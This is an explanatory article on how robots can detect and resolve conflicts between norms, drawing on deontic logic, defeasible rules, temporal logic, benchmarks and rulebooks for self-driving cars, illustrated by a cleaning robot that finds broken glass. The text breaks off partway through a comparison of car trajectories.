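# Resolving conflicts between norms in robot decision-making

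## What a norm conflict is and why robots meet them

A norm conflict occurs when no available course of action satisfies every norm that applies. A norm is a rule about what an agent must do, must not do or may do in a given context. A robot that works among people has to follow many norms at once, including the duties of its job, safety rules, moral prohibitions and ordinary manners. Philosophers debated conflicts between such rules long before robots existed. Robotics adds a practical difficulty because a robot facing a conflict still has to do something.

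Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, describe a vacuum cleaning robot that looks after two rooms. It comes upon broken glass in one room while a person in the other is talking on the phone. Four norms apply to it:

- keep all the rooms clean (a duty);
- avoid damage to itself (a safety norm);
- do not injure humans or let them come to injury (a moral norm);
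- do not talk to people while they are speaking (a social norm).

Vacuuming up the glass damages the robot. Leaving it there keeps the floor dirty and injures the person if they walk in without knowing. The robot can warn the person, who could then enter the room safely, but a warning now would interrupt the call and still leave the floor dirty. Whatever the robot does, it breaks at least one of the four norms.

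### Norms, and where their conflicts come from

An obligation is a norm about what the agent must do, a prohibition is about what it must not do, and a permission is about what it may do. Any one of these can be used to define the other two. In the traditional scheme, an act is forbidden when omitting it is obligatory, and permitted when omitting it is not obligatory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) traces this scheme back to medieval thought. All four of the robot's norms can therefore count as obligations, including the prohibitions.

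Human norms involve more than this. Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, define a norm as an instruction to perform or not perform an action in a context, provided that enough members of a community follow the instruction and demand that others follow it too. This demand separates a norm, such as queueing for coffee, from a common habit, such as putting milk in it. The robot's rule against damaging itself fits this definition poorly because the demand comes from an owner or manufacturer rather than a community, so the looser definition is more useful for machines.

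Most of the properties that Malle and colleagues find in human norms also matter for robots. Norms come in different types and are very specific to context. When the researchers asked people which prescriptions applied in everyday scenes such as a boardroom or a jogging path, 95% of the answers were given for only one scene. Norms vary in how many people follow them and in how strongly people demand them, from "frowned upon" to "forbidden". They seem to form networks, with widely shared norms at the core and weaker ones at the edge. Norms also conflict, and the strength of the demand then has to help decide which one to follow, because breaking a strong norm is worse than breaking a weak one. The 95% figure comes from preliminary studies that the paper only sketches, but almost any method for resolving conflicts needs some way to account for how strong each norm is.

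Malle and colleagues argue that a robot that has only learned to copy what people do, or to seek approval and avoid rebuke, has no representation of the norms behind the behaviour. It may behave well most of the time, but it cannot recognise that two norms conflict, because it has no norms to compare, and it cannot explain afterwards which one it broke.

Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026), in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, doubt that anyone could state all the exceptions to a norm in advance, which would make it hard to write norms that never conflict. They imagine a woman named Karli who tells her AI agent not to share her medical records. Later she marries and allows it to tell her husband about her prescriptions, and later still she requires it to tell her children about her health conditions. These instructions conflict, although each is sensible when she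 gives it.

*LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) for home robots, includes conflicts between two residents and conflicts between a request and the robot's ethics and safety rules. *RobotValues* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) contains 8,707 generated household scenes in which a robot's options serve different values. In one scene, there is water on the hallway floor and a woman is crouching against the wall in tears, and the robot can mop or try to comfort her. The researchers tested ten vision-language models on these scenes. Such models take in images and text, and roboticists use them as planners. The models tended to favour safety over privacy, and when told to prioritise a value that went against their usual preferences, they chose the wrong action 80% of the time on average. Language models also wrote the scenes, so the collection is better evidence of which conflicts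 are plausible at home than of how often they happen. *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) gives an outdoor example in which a hiking partner is stuck in mud, and keeping a safe distance conflicts with helping.

Norm conflicts differ from cases where a norm merely gets in the way of a task. *NormAct* (2026), another benchmark, scores the two separately. In one of its tasks, an agent can reach its goal by taking a ball but breaks a norm by doing so. That agent can comply by leaving the ball alone and failing the task. The cleaning robot can't comply by failing its task, because the task is itself one of its norms.

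### Why the logic of obligation breaks down

The formal definition that Kasenberg and Scheutz use comes from Goble's *Normative Conflicts and The Logic of 'Ought'* (2009):

Conflict(φ, ψ) ↔ O φ ∧ O ψ ∧ ¬◇(φ ∧ ψ)

O stands for "it is obligatory that" and ◇ for "it is possible that", so the line means that φ and ψ are each obligatory but cannot both hold. This covers only pairs of norms. A larger set can conflict even when every pair in it is compatible, as when a robot must run three errands but its battery holds enough charge for only two of them, whichever two it picks.

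"Possible" has to mean possible in the circumstances. The wording of "keep the rooms clean" and "avoid damage" allows a robot to obey both, and on most days it does. The glass causes the conflict. A robot therefore cannot find all its conflicts by comparing the wording of its norms; it also needs a model of what its actions will do.

Conflicts between norms seem commonplace, as Goble remarks. Deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with obligation and permission, seems the natural tool for reasoning about them, but its standard version makes them impossible because one of its axioms is that if something is obligatory, its opposite is not. Deleting the axiom does not help much, because the remaining rules then turn a single conflict into an obligation to do everything.

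Nair, in *Consequences of Reasoning with Conflicting Obligations*, reaches this result from two inferences that look harmless. If drivers ought to stay below fifty miles per hour, they ought to stay below a hundred, since whatever follows from an obligatory thing is obligatory too. And if Smith ought to fight in the army or do public service, and his religion means that he ought not to fight, then he ought to do public service. Applied to the robot, the two inferences run as follows:

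1. The robot ought to vacuum up the glass, to keep the room clean.
2. The robot ought not to vacuum up the glass, because that would damage it.
3. If it vacuums up the glass, then it vacuums up the glass or unplugs the fridge. So, from line 1 and the speed-limit inference, it ought to do one or the other.
4. By line 2 it ought not to do the first. So, by Smith's inference, it ought to unplug the fridge.

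The reasoning in the fridge example would make any act a duty, including injuring the person on the phone. A robot that reasoned this way could no longer tell its duties from other acts. Logicians call this result deontic explosion.

Logicians have built logics that tolerate conflicts, usually by giving up some principle, but these logics tend to block ordinary conclusions as well as absurd ones. Suppose someone has promised one friend to meet Jones and another friend not to. They also ought to visit Tom and, if they visit him, to deliver a letter. The letter has nothing to do with Jones, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the main conflict-tolerant logics no longer yield the duty to deliver it.

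Nair argues that no deontic logic can both keep everyday inferences and avoid the explosion, because in any logic in the strict sense, extra premises never cancel a conclusion and a conclusion can serve as a premise for the next step. The alternative is reasoning that gives up at least one of these features, for instance by withdrawing a conclusion once a conflict comes to light. Kasenberg and Scheutz instead have the robot work out which of its norms it can still keep, without trying to repair the rules of inference.

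### Conflicts that go away and conflicts that do not

Some conflicts disappear on closer inspection. The conflict between warning the person and not interrupting them is probably one, because few people who object to interruptions mean to rule out "mind the glass". An exception for danger resolves it. Better information can also resolve it, since a robot that learns the call has ended can speak without interrupting anybody.

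The conflict between cleaning and self-protection is harder to resolve. The glass will not disappear on its own and the robot has no gentler way to remove it, so either the floor stays dirty or the robot gets damaged. Even if everyone agrees which loss is smaller, the robot has to accept one of them.

In easy conflicts, philosophers say that one requirement overrides the other. A parent who has agreed to meet a friend for lunch should obviously take their child to hospital instead if the child starts choking, though the lunch was still an obligation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas*, the British moral philosopher W. D. Ross held that someone who breaks a fairly trivial promise to help a person in need should still make it up to the person they promised.

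Philosophers have long disputed whether there are also conflicts in which neither requirement overrides the other. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a guard at a Nazi camp makes Sophie choose which of her two children he will kill, and if she refuses, both die. She has the same duty to each child, so ranking duties cannot help her choose. Bernard Williams, Ruth Marcus and others who believe in irresolvable dilemmas argue that a person in her position would rightly feel guilt after either choice. If guilt is fitting only for wrongdoing, she does wrong whatever she does. Opponents answer that her duty is to save one child or the other, and that the fitting emotion is regret. For example, an army medic who has to amputate a leg with too little anaesthetic regrets the pain intensely but has done nothing wrong.

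Opponents of dilemmas also have a logical argument. It assumes that an agent who ought to do each of two things ought to do both, and that "ought" implies "can". In a dilemma, an agent ought to do each of two things but cannot do both, which contradicts these principles. One therefore has to reject either a principle or the possibility of dilemmas, and defenders of dilemmas mostly reject a principle.

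A robot designer can leave much of this dispute unresolved, since the robot has to choose something in any case. The dispute matters more for whether the robot should tell people afterwards that it did the right thing but something was lost, or that it did wrong because every option was wrong. Part of the dispute does affect the choice itself. The philosopher Lisa Tessman argues that some moral requirements are non-negotiable, meaning that no benefit can counterbalance a violation. A robot that adds up all violations on a single scale instead treats every norm as negotiable.

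### Describing the robot's situation precisely

To compare courses of action, the robot needs a model of what its actions might lead to. Kasenberg and Scheutz use a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions and the probabilities that an action taken in one state leads to another. For the cleaning robot, a state includes where the robot and the person are, how much glass is on the floor, and how much battery charge and "health" the robot has left. The robot's actions include moving, vacuuming, docking, waiting and warning the person.

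The person moves at random, so a fixed list of steps would soon go out of date. The robot instead needs a policy, a rule that specifies which action to take in each situation. Some policies depend only on the present state, while others depend on the whole history.

The norms need a language of their own, since nearly all of them are about time. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for statements with words like "always", "eventually" and "until". With G for "at all times from now on", U for "until" and ¬ for "not", the duty to clean is

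G roomsClean

and the norm against interrupting is, for every h,

G (human(h) → (¬talk(r) U ¬talking(h)))

or in words: at all times, if h is a human, the robot r does not talk until h is not talking. Once h falls silent the condition holds at once and the robot may speak. Formulas are more exact than the sentences they replace, and sometimes in unwelcome ways. On the usual definition of "until", the awaited event has to happen eventually, so a person who never hung up would put the robot in breach of this norm however quiet it kept.

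The cleaning formula is false as soon as there is glass on the floor, and nothing the robot does later can make it true. An LTL formula is either true or false of a whole course of events, so the probability of keeping all four norms is zero under every policy. A robot that maximised that probability would have no reason to warn the person rather than sit in a corner. It needs a measure of how badly each policy breaks the norms, and Kasenberg and Scheutz provide one by giving each norm a weight.

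### What physical action adds

Karli's agent can always keep quiet. Olson and colleagues use norms as guard rails. Their agent carries out a plan only if it can prove the plan permissible, and an obligation makes an act permissible without giving the agent any intention to perform it. This is a sensible default for a dialogue system with someone's medical records, but a cleaning robot built on the same principle could stand beside the glass and do nothing while the person walked in, and still be within its guard rails.

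Waiting is one of the actions a cleaning robot can choose, just as vacuuming is, and it also has effects. The floor stays dirty for another time step, the battery loses one unit unless the robot is at its dock, and the person may come in. The person stays put during the call, but afterwards changes rooms with probability 0.125 at each step, so within six steps they are more likely than not to have walked into the glass. Long deliberation gives them more time to reach it, and Malle and colleagues warn that comparing every possible plan with every norm would soon overwhelm a computer. They suggest comparing plans only with the norms of the context at hand.

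Even simple acts have uncertain outcomes. The robot needs one time step to reach the person, and there is an 80% chance that the call will still be going on by then, so the robot cannot know when it sets out whether its warning will be an interruption. Some effects also cannot be undone. An apology may repair an interruption, but it will not heal a cut foot. The robot can recharge its battery at the dock, but it never regains lost health, and if it has none left, it permanently loses the ability to act.

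Someone who builds such a robot has a number of decisions to make, roughly in this order:

1. Which norms the robot has, in which contexts each one applies, and in what form the robot stores them.
2. How the robot finds out that it cannot keep them all.
3. How it checks whether an exception or more information would remove the conflict.
4. If neither does, whether some norms always come before others, or whether enough small violations can outweigh a large one.
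5. Where the ranks or weights come from, and whose judgment they reflect.
6. When the robot should ask a person, and what it does while it waits for the answer.
7. How to test the finished design, against people's judgments and in simulation, before the robot goes to work in someone's home.

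## Detecting a conflict and checking whether an exception settles it

A robot can look for conflicts by comparing its norms with one another or by predicting what its actions would lead to. Comparing norms takes less computation. Most methods for this come from research on multi-agent systems, in which many independent programs share an environment and norms keep them from interfering with one another. Santos, Zahn and colleagues survey some thirty proposals from this field in *Detection and Resolution of Normative Conflicts in Multi-agent Systems* and divide conflicts into direct and indirect ones.

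A program can detect a direct conflict from the norms alone, as when one norm requires vacuuming the hall at eight and another prohibits it. In an indirect conflict, the norms mention different acts, so the program also needs information about how the acts are related. For example, an order to vacuum the nursery at two conflicts with a ban on noise during the baby's nap, but a program can detect this only if its data show that vacuuming is noisy and that the baby naps at two.

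A clash between a permission and a prohibition is less serious. If the owner allows the robot onto the balcony and the building's rules forbid it, the robot can respect both by staying inside, since a permission doesn't require it to go out. Some researchers therefore call this an inconsistency rather than a conflict.

Designers can compare the norms before the robot starts work, when they have time to repair them, but they cannot foresee every situation. Comparing the norms during operation catches conflicts that arise from the day's events, but it takes computing time. All the detection methods in the survey compare norms only two at a time, so they would miss the conflict between the robot's three errands. The robot can run any two of them on one charge, but not all three.

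Working out the consequences catches that case too. If the robot has a Markov decision process of its surroundings and its norms are LTL formulas, it can test them all at once:

1. It turns each formula into an automaton, a simple machine that follows events step by step and keeps track of what the norm still requires.
2. It combines the automata with the decision process, so that each state records both the condition of the house and the standing of every norm.
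3. It computes the highest probability, over all policies, of keeping every norm.

If the result is zero, no policy has any chance of satisfying all the norms, and the robot has found a conflict. For the three errands, the result is one for every pair and zero for all three together. To find which norms are responsible, the robot can repeat the calculation for smaller groups, but the number of groups grows quickly, from 15 for four norms to more than a million for twenty.

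With glass on the floor, G roomsClean has probability zero on its own, so the robot has found a broken norm rather than a conflict. A conflict would arise if the duty were instead to have the floor clean again within ten steps. The robot could satisfy that norm by vacuuming or the norm against damage by staying away, but the probability of satisfying both would be zero.

The result can also be low without being zero. If the robot has to give its warning as soon as it reaches the person, there is a 20% chance that the call will already be over and the warning will interrupt nobody. This is not a conflict by the strict definition, but a robot that planned only for strict conflicts would be unprepared for the interruption 80% of the time.

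### Three maxims for exceptions

Many conflicts disappear once the robot treats one norm as an exception to another, and then it has nothing to weigh. This takes defeasible rules, which hold unless a stronger or more specific rule overrides them. Lawyers have three old maxims about which rule should give way, and many of the methods in the survey use at least one of them:

- The higher authority prevails (*lex superior*). The owner has told the robot to stay out of the study, and a visiting child tells it to vacuum in there. It stays out.
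- The more specific rule prevails (*lex specialis*). "Do not talk to people who are on the phone" gives way to "warn people about broken glass, even if they are on the phone".
- The later rule prevails (*lex posterior*). An owner who asked for vacuuming at eight in January and at ten in March wants it at ten.

Each maxim has limits. The system of Şensoy and colleagues, which Santos and colleagues describe, lets the later rule prevail only if both rules come from the same authority. This makes sense in a home, where a guest could otherwise cancel the owner's orders by speaking last. The system lets the more specific rule prevail only if it can count as an exception to the general one and both belong to the same organisation.

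The maxims can also conflict with each other. Suppose that on Monday the owner tells the robot to warn her about any broken glass, and on Tuesday she tells it not to talk to her that afternoon. A glass then falls and breaks in the next room. The robot should warn her if the more specific order (Monday's) takes priority, but stay silent if the later one does. Authority and recency conflict when the manufacturer has ruled out carrying hot liquids and the owner later asks for a cup of tea. A designer who uses several maxims has to decide which of them comes first, which is why García-Camino and colleagues, also in the survey, require a complete order.

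### A small rule set, step by step

Defeasible deontic logic lets a robot apply exceptions mechanically. Neufeld (2023), in *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, uses a version with strict rules, written →, which have no exceptions, and defeasible rules, written ⇒, which do. An O after the arrow means that the rule creates an obligation. The sign > between two rules means that the one on the left wins if they clash. Part of the broken-glass case then looks like this:

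- r1: ⇒O clear (the floor must be clear)
- r2: glass → ¬clear (a floor with glass on it is not clear)
- r3: call ⇒O ¬speak (if the person is on a call, do not speak to them)
- r4: ¬clear ⇒O speak (if the floor is not clear, tell the person)
- r4 > r3

Rule r4 is a contrary-to-duty obligation, a duty that arises only after the robot has broken another duty, in this case r1.

To establish a conclusion, the robot needs a rule that supports it and whose conditions hold. It then has to deal with every rule that supports the opposite, either because that rule's conditions fail or because a stronger rule applies. With glass on the floor and a call in progress, the reasoning runs as follows:

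1. By r2, the floor is not clear. The rule is strict, so nothing can override this.
2. By r1, the floor ought to be clear. No rule supports the opposite, so the duty stands, and the robot is in breach of it.
3. Since the floor is not clear, r4 applies and supports a duty to speak.
4. Since there is a call, r3 applies and supports a duty not to speak.
5. Because r4 > r3, the robot ought to speak.

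If there is no glass, r2 and r4 no longer apply, nothing conflicts with r3, and the robot ought to keep quiet. Adding the fact that there is a glass therefore cancels a conclusion, which Nair argued no logic in the strict sense can allow. If the designer forgets the line r4 > r3, the two rules block each other and the robot has no duty either to speak or to keep quiet. This leaves the robot without guidance, but it is much better than deontic explosion, which would also create unrelated duties such as unplugging the fridge.

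The reasoning is also fast. Its running time grows only in proportion to the number of rules and basic statements, and SPINdle, the program Neufeld uses, can handle thousands of rules in under three seconds.

Contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply when another duty has been broken, have troubled logicians for decades. In a well-known example, you ought not to murder, but if you do murder someone, you ought to do it gently. Standard deontic logic cannot handle the second duty once somebody has broken the first. Neufeld distinguishes duties that compensate for a breach, like paying a fee, from duties that only make a breach less bad. Someone who pays the fee every time may break the original rule as often as they like, but murdering gently does not make murder permissible.

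LTL has difficulty with duties that apply only once another duty has been breached. Neufeld shows this with a computer game in which a merchant gathers wood and ore. The merchant must keep out of dangerous areas, but if it is in one and bandits attack, it must negotiate by handing over its goods. Every route from home passes through one dangerous area, but the merchant can avoid a later one. An LTL formula that requires full compliance never lets the merchant leave home. A formula that requires only the negotiation lets it walk through both areas. With defeasible rules and a procedure for choosing the lesser evil, the merchant crosses the unavoidable area, gives up its goods there, and avoids the other one.

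### Instructions that keep changing

In the rule set above, somebody had to write down that r4 overrides r3. Householders don't rank their instructions this way. They give them one at a time, change their minds, and expect the robot to adapt. Some systems handle a new instruction by rewriting the old ones. For example, if the robot must mop the kitchen between six and nine and the owner then bans it from running after eight, the program changes "nine" to "eight". But a long chain of such edits is hard to maintain, especially when the owner later withdraws the ban.

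Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2024), in *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts*, keep every instruction as given and recompute which norms hold now. In their calculus, obligations carry over to more general acts, so someone who must wear a helmet must wear head protection. They do not carry over to more specific acts, so someone who must cook on Monday can cook whatever they like. Prohibitions do carry over to more specific acts, so someone who must not cook must not cook vegetables. A later instruction can block any of these inferences.

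Olson and colleagues conclude from this that the maxim about the more specific rule is a "red herring". In their view, "you must cook on Monday" and "you cannot cook vegetables in the morning" do not conflict, because one can obey both by cooking something else. The specific rule only seems to take priority because it rules out cooking vegetables on Monday morning. When an obligation and a prohibition do conflict, the order of the instructions matters. If "you cannot cook vegetables" comes first and "you must help cook vegetables" second, helping becomes an exception to the ban. If the order is reversed, the ban covers helping too, and the earlier obligation lapses entirely. A maxim that always favoured the specific rule would give the same answer in both cases.

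This is convincing for cooking, but it causes a problem for the owner who asked for warnings on Monday and silence on Tuesday. A warning is a specific kind of talking, so her later ban would cancel the duty to warn, and the robot would let her walk into the glass. Olson and colleagues take a speaker in this position to be overriding the earlier order, but it seems more likely that she wasn't thinking about glass when she asked for silence.

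The calculus also misses some practical conflicts. "Keep the floor clean" and "do not damage yourself" overlap only in cleaning that causes damage, so the robot is expected to follow both by cleaning some other way. But a robot with only a vacuum cleaner has no other way to clean up broken glass. The calculus compares kinds of acts and does not account for which acts are available at the moment, so a robot that uses it still needs the probability test or something similar.

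In 2026, Olson and colleagues used norms as guard rails in SocialBot, a dialogue agent that runs on a related set of rules. People can teach it their preferences and privacy norms, and when it cannot prove that it may share something, it answers that it can't say. By default, then, it treats anything nobody has allowed as forbidden. The researchers consider that default reasonable for private information, and the opposite one reasonable for simple acts such as walking or sitting. A home robot would probably need both, since it could hardly ask permission for every movement.

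SocialBot gave the right answer in all 1,536 dialogues of a test set. In one, a user called Plato says that he likes juice and soda, forbids the agent to tell Socrates about his taste in drinks, and then allows it to share his taste in juice. When Socrates asks, the agent does not tell him, because under SocialBot's rules a prohibition overrides a permission where the two overlap and neither contains the other, regardless of which came first. The researchers generated the dialogues to cover every combination of conflicts and wrote the correct answers themselves, so the result shows that the program follows its rules, but not whether the people giving the instructions would have meant the same thing. SocialBot also considers only one person's norms at a time, so it cannot resolve a disagreement between two members of a household.

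### The Legislated Planner

SocialBot's only decision is whether to share a piece of information, and it receives its facts as sentences. A robot has to get its facts from a camera and turn its conclusions into movements. Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, connected defeasible deontic logic to a simulated robot arm to find out how well this works. Their system, the Legislated Planner, repeats the following steps:

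1. A planner proposes sequences of up to three pushes.
2. A world model, a neural network that has learned to predict what happens next, predicts the result of each push from the camera image.
3. Small programs called probes read the relevant facts from the prediction, such as the position of an object.
4. A logic program applies the laws to these facts, and the planner discards pushes that it expects to be illegal.
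5. The arm carries out the first push of the best remaining plan, and the process starts again.

The robot arm has to push a cube across a three-by-three grid to the cell opposite its starting point. The middle cell is off limits, but the robot can earn an exception. A yellow sign obliges it to take the cube to a yellow cell first. If the cube has stayed out of the middle cell on the way, the sign turns green and the robot may use that cell. If it hasn't, the sign turns red and the robot must stop. If the cube is ever in the middle cell illegally, the robot also has a contrary-to-duty obligation to leave that cell.

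The researchers make the robot stop by deliberately giving it two conflicting rules. When the sign is red, one rule requires the cube to be in the middle cell and another prohibits it. A further rule requires the robot to stop moving when these two conflict. Stopping is safe for an arm with a cube, but stopping next to broken glass would leave the person in danger.

The robot obeyed the law in 64.7% of 400 runs, about 5.9 times as often as the same robot without laws. It reached its goal in 66.2% of runs, while the robot without laws nearly always did. A third version used a simple weighted penalty for each violation instead of discarding illegal pushes. It reached the goal in 95.8% of runs but kept the cube out of the middle cell in only 44.8%. The robot with laws also responded to its earned exception. When it could enter the middle cell, it did so 7.4% of the time while the ban was in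 force and 53.5% of the time under a green sign.

In another experiment, the researchers added a law partway through each run that required the cube to return to its starting cell and cancelled any green sign. The cube was in the middle cell then in 152 of 400 runs, and in 112 of these it had permission to be there until the law changed. Because of the duty to leave, the cube was out by the next step in 114 of the 152 cases. A household robot will face this problem whenever an owner withdraws a permission that the robot is already using.

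More than a third of the runs still broke the law, mostly because the robot got the facts wrong. Its predictions of the cube's position were off by 3.1 centimetres on average, on cells about 13 centimetres wide, and by 19 centimetres or more in the worst 1% of cases. The logic worked correctly but from wrong inputs, so 68 of its 129 orders to leave the middle cell came when the cube wasn't there. When the researchers gave the robot the cube's true position, it obeyed the law in 93% of runs. Without perfect perception, adding a four-centimetre safety margin around the cube raised the share of runs that obeyed the law from 64.7% to 88.7%, and the robot also reached its goal more often. The margin doesn't cover the rare errors that are larger than a cell.

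The other failure comes after the verdict. An engineer has to decide whether "Keep out of the middle cell" applies to the cube's centre or to every part of it, and whether it applies all along the path or only where the cube comes to rest. Waldner and colleagues scored the same runs under each reading. The robot respected the ban in 65.5% of runs on the strictest reading and 97.8% on the most lenient. Similarly, someone who tells a cleaning robot to stay out of the nursery probably hasn't considered whether its brush may stick out over the threshold.

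Neither failure came from a lack of computing power. A legal verdict took 16.6 milliseconds, while planning each push took about 12.5 seconds. Cognizant AI Lab's *Can We Build the Law Into How Robots Act?* (2026) concludes that making the reasoner's inputs and outputs reliable was the harder problem. The system records which rule applied at each decision and which facts triggered it, so an engineer can at least find out whether a violation came from perception or from the rules.

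### When no action complies

The Legislated Planner discards illegal actions, but a robot also needs a way to choose when every action is illegal. Neufeld proposes one for agents trained by reinforcement learning, which learn by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. A separate program, the normative supervisor, checks the agent's options at each step. It translates the situation into facts, applies the norms in defeasible deontic logic, and removes the actions that would break a norm. The agent then picks the remaining action it has learned to value most. If every action would break a norm, the supervisor leaves only those that break the fewest.

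Neufeld tested this on the video game *Pac-Man*, where the player can earn points by eating ghosts, and added a norm against eating them. In 1,000 games, an agent that had learned to hunt ghosts ate only 43 of them and still won 90.7% of the time. It ate a ghost only when it had no compliant move left, usually because it was trapped between two ghosts. When a second norm made eating the blue ghost worse than eating the orange one, the agent ate 2 blue ghosts and 34 orange ones in another 1,000 games.

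How well counting broken norms works depends on how well the designer has written the exceptions. Under the four original norms of the broken-glass case, every option breaks the cleaning norm because the floor is already dirty. Vacuuming also damages the robot and warning also interrupts the call, so each breaks two norms. Sitting still breaks only one, since nobody has been hurt yet, so the supervisor would choose it. If rules r1 to r4 replace the norms about cleaning and interrupting, a warning breaks only the duty to keep the floor clear, while sitting still also breaks the duty to speak. The supervisor would then choose the warning.

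Even then, the supervisor looks only one step ahead. Neufeld gives the example of a self-driving car that has planned its route without regard to the law and drives down a one-way street that ends at a private road. The car should have taken another street, but the supervisor does not intervene until the end of this one, when the car can only trespass or reverse illegally. In a small version of *Pac-Man*, the supervised agent never ate a ghost, but it won only 46.6% of its games, compared with 68.5% without supervision, because it had learned to play without the norm and could not plan around it.

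### What exceptions cannot settle

A warning does not resolve the conflict between cleaning and self-protection, and neither do the maxims. The two norms may well come from the same manufacturer on the same day, and neither is an exception to the other. The maxims also fail when two residents with equal authority give opposite orders, because a later order overrides only earlier orders from the same person.

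A designer could declare one of the two rules superior. The logic would apply that decision, but it provides no basis for choosing between the rules. The designer would then be ranking the norms rather than looking for an exception. The ranking would also apply regardless of how much was at stake. A robot that always put self-protection first would leave a whole broken window on the floor to avoid scratching its brush, while one that always put cleaning first would wreck its motor to pick up a single splinter.

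Applying defeasible rules also requires facts, and the robot often has only probabilities. A rule can require a warning if someone is about to step on the glass, but it does not specify whether a one-in-eight chance that the person will change rooms is enough to require one.

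## Ranking norms in a fixed order

Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics are the best-known ranking of norms for robots. Asimov introduced them in the short story "Runaround" (1942). The First Law prohibits a robot from injuring people or, by doing nothing, letting them come to harm. The Second Law requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First Law. The Third Law requires it to protect itself unless this conflicts with either of the first two. The "unless" clauses put human safety above obedience, and obedience above self-protection.

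This ranking resolves the conflict between cleaning and self-protection, which exceptions could not. The duty to clean is an order, so it outranks self-protection, and the robot vacuums up the glass even though this damages it. The ranking is less strict in "Runaround" itself. A robot on Mercury is casually ordered to fetch selenium from a dangerous pool, but its makers have given it an unusually strong Third Law because it was expensive. The order and the danger balance out, and the robot runs in circles around the pool.

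That could not happen under a fixed ranking, in which no gain on a lower norm can make up for a loss on a higher one. To compare two courses of action, the robot starts with the top norm. If one course breaks that norm less badly, the robot prefers it and ignores all the other norms. If the two are equal, the robot moves on to the next norm, and so on until it finds a difference. Mathematicians call this a lexicographic order because dictionaries sort words the same way, with "azure" before "baby" whatever the later letters are. In symbols, number the norms from 1 (the highest) downwards and let vᵢ(x) be how badly course of action x breaks norm i. Then x is better than y if there is a norm k for which

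vᵢ(x) = vᵢ(y) for every i < k, and vₖ(x) < vₖ(y)

Suppose that the person will walk into the room soon after the call, and that a designer scores the cleaning robot's options like this:

| | People injured | Time steps with a dirty floor | Robot health lost | Interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum up the glass | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Warn the person | 0 | 20 | 0 | 1 |
| Do nothing | 1 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

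If the designer ranks the norms in the order of the columns, the robot first rules out doing nothing, because that ends in an injury. Vacuuming and warning are equal on injuries, so the robot compares them on the state of the floor and chooses to vacuum. If the designer swaps the two middle columns, the robot warns the person instead. The number of interruptions makes no difference in either case, because the robot decides before it reaches the last column. Of the 24 possible orders of these four norms, 14 make the robot vacuum, 5 make it warn the person and 5 make it do nothing.

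### Measuring how badly a norm is broken

The robot's choice depends on how the options are scored as well as on the order of the norms. Suppose the designer replaces the second column with a yes-or-no test of whether the floor is ever dirty. The floor is already dirty, so all three options now break the cleaning norm equally. The robot then moves on to the next column, its own health, and gives a warning instead of vacuuming, even though the order is the same.

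In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Censi, Slutsky and colleagues give every norm a violation metric, a function that scores how badly each course of action breaks the norm, with zero meaning full compliance. They developed the method for self-driving cars at nuTonomy. They assume that a car may have to break any of its rules for a good reason, so its designers should specify what it ought to do when that happens.

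The first example Censi and colleagues give is a speed limit of 45 km/h. A yes-or-no test gives a score of 1 to any drive that ever exceeds the limit, so if a car has to speed up to get out of danger, slowing down again does not improve its score. Censi and colleagues suggest measuring how long the car spends above the limit, or multiplying that time by how far its top speed exceeds the limit. These two metrics can rank the same drives differently. If only time counts, ten seconds at 46 km/h is worse than five seconds at 90 km/h. If the excess counts too, the scores are 10 and 225, and the faster drive is much worse.

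Censi and colleagues also consider a collision with a person. A ban on collisions gives the car no guidance once a collision is unavoidable. They instead measure the kinetic energy that the car transfers to human bodies. A moving car's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed, so braking from 40 to 20 km/h before the impact removes three quarters of it. Under this metric, braking improves the result even when the car can't stop in time. The method never rejects a request as impossible. If every outcome is catastrophic, the car picks the least catastrophic one.

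Choosing a metric also involves moral judgments. If the car adds up the energy over everyone it hits, one blow to one person counts the same as two blows with half the energy to two people. Many people would disagree with that, and the ranking doesn't settle the question. A ranking stops a robot from accepting injuries in exchange for comfort, but the robot still weighs injuries against each other using whatever formula its designer chose.

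### Rulebooks

A complete ranking requires a decision about every pair of norms, including pairs that nobody has thought about. Censi and colleagues avoid this with a rulebook, a set of violation metrics with a priority order that may leave some pairs equal or unranked. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives an example of each relation. Avoiding collisions ranks above using the indicators correctly. Staying on the drivable part of the road ranks equal to respecting the direction of the lane. The safety of property and of animals are unranked relative to each other.

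Formally, a ranking of norms only has to be a preorder. This means that each norm ranks at least as high as itself, and that if norm A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C.

The robot treats course of action x as at least as good as course y if, for every norm that x breaks worse than y does, there is a higher-ranking norm that x breaks less badly than y does. If every norm ranks above or below every other, this rule gives the same results as the lexicographic comparison. Otherwise, it may leave some courses of action unranked relative to each other.

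Censi and colleagues illustrate this with a car that finds an obstacle in its lane. It has four possible trajectories. On a, it stops behind the obstacle. On b, it squeezes past without leaving its lane. On c and d, it crosses the lane boundary and passes at a safe distance, with d taking a longer way round. To keep the example simple, three of the four metrics take only the values 0 and 1:

| Trajectory | Blocked by the obstacle | Too close to the obstacle | Leaves the lane | Path length |
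|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | 0 | shortest |
| b | 0 | 1 | 0 | second shortest |
| c | 0 | 0 | 1 | second longest |
| d | 0 | 0 | 1 | longest |

The rulebook puts the norm against being blocked at the top and path length at the bottom. Clearance (keeping a safe distance from the obstacle) and lane keeping are both in between, and neither ranks above the other. The six pairs of trajectories then compare as follows:

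- b, c and d are all better than a. Each has a longer path than a, and c and d also leave the lane, but a is blocked, and that norm outranks the others.
- c is better than d, because they differ only in length.
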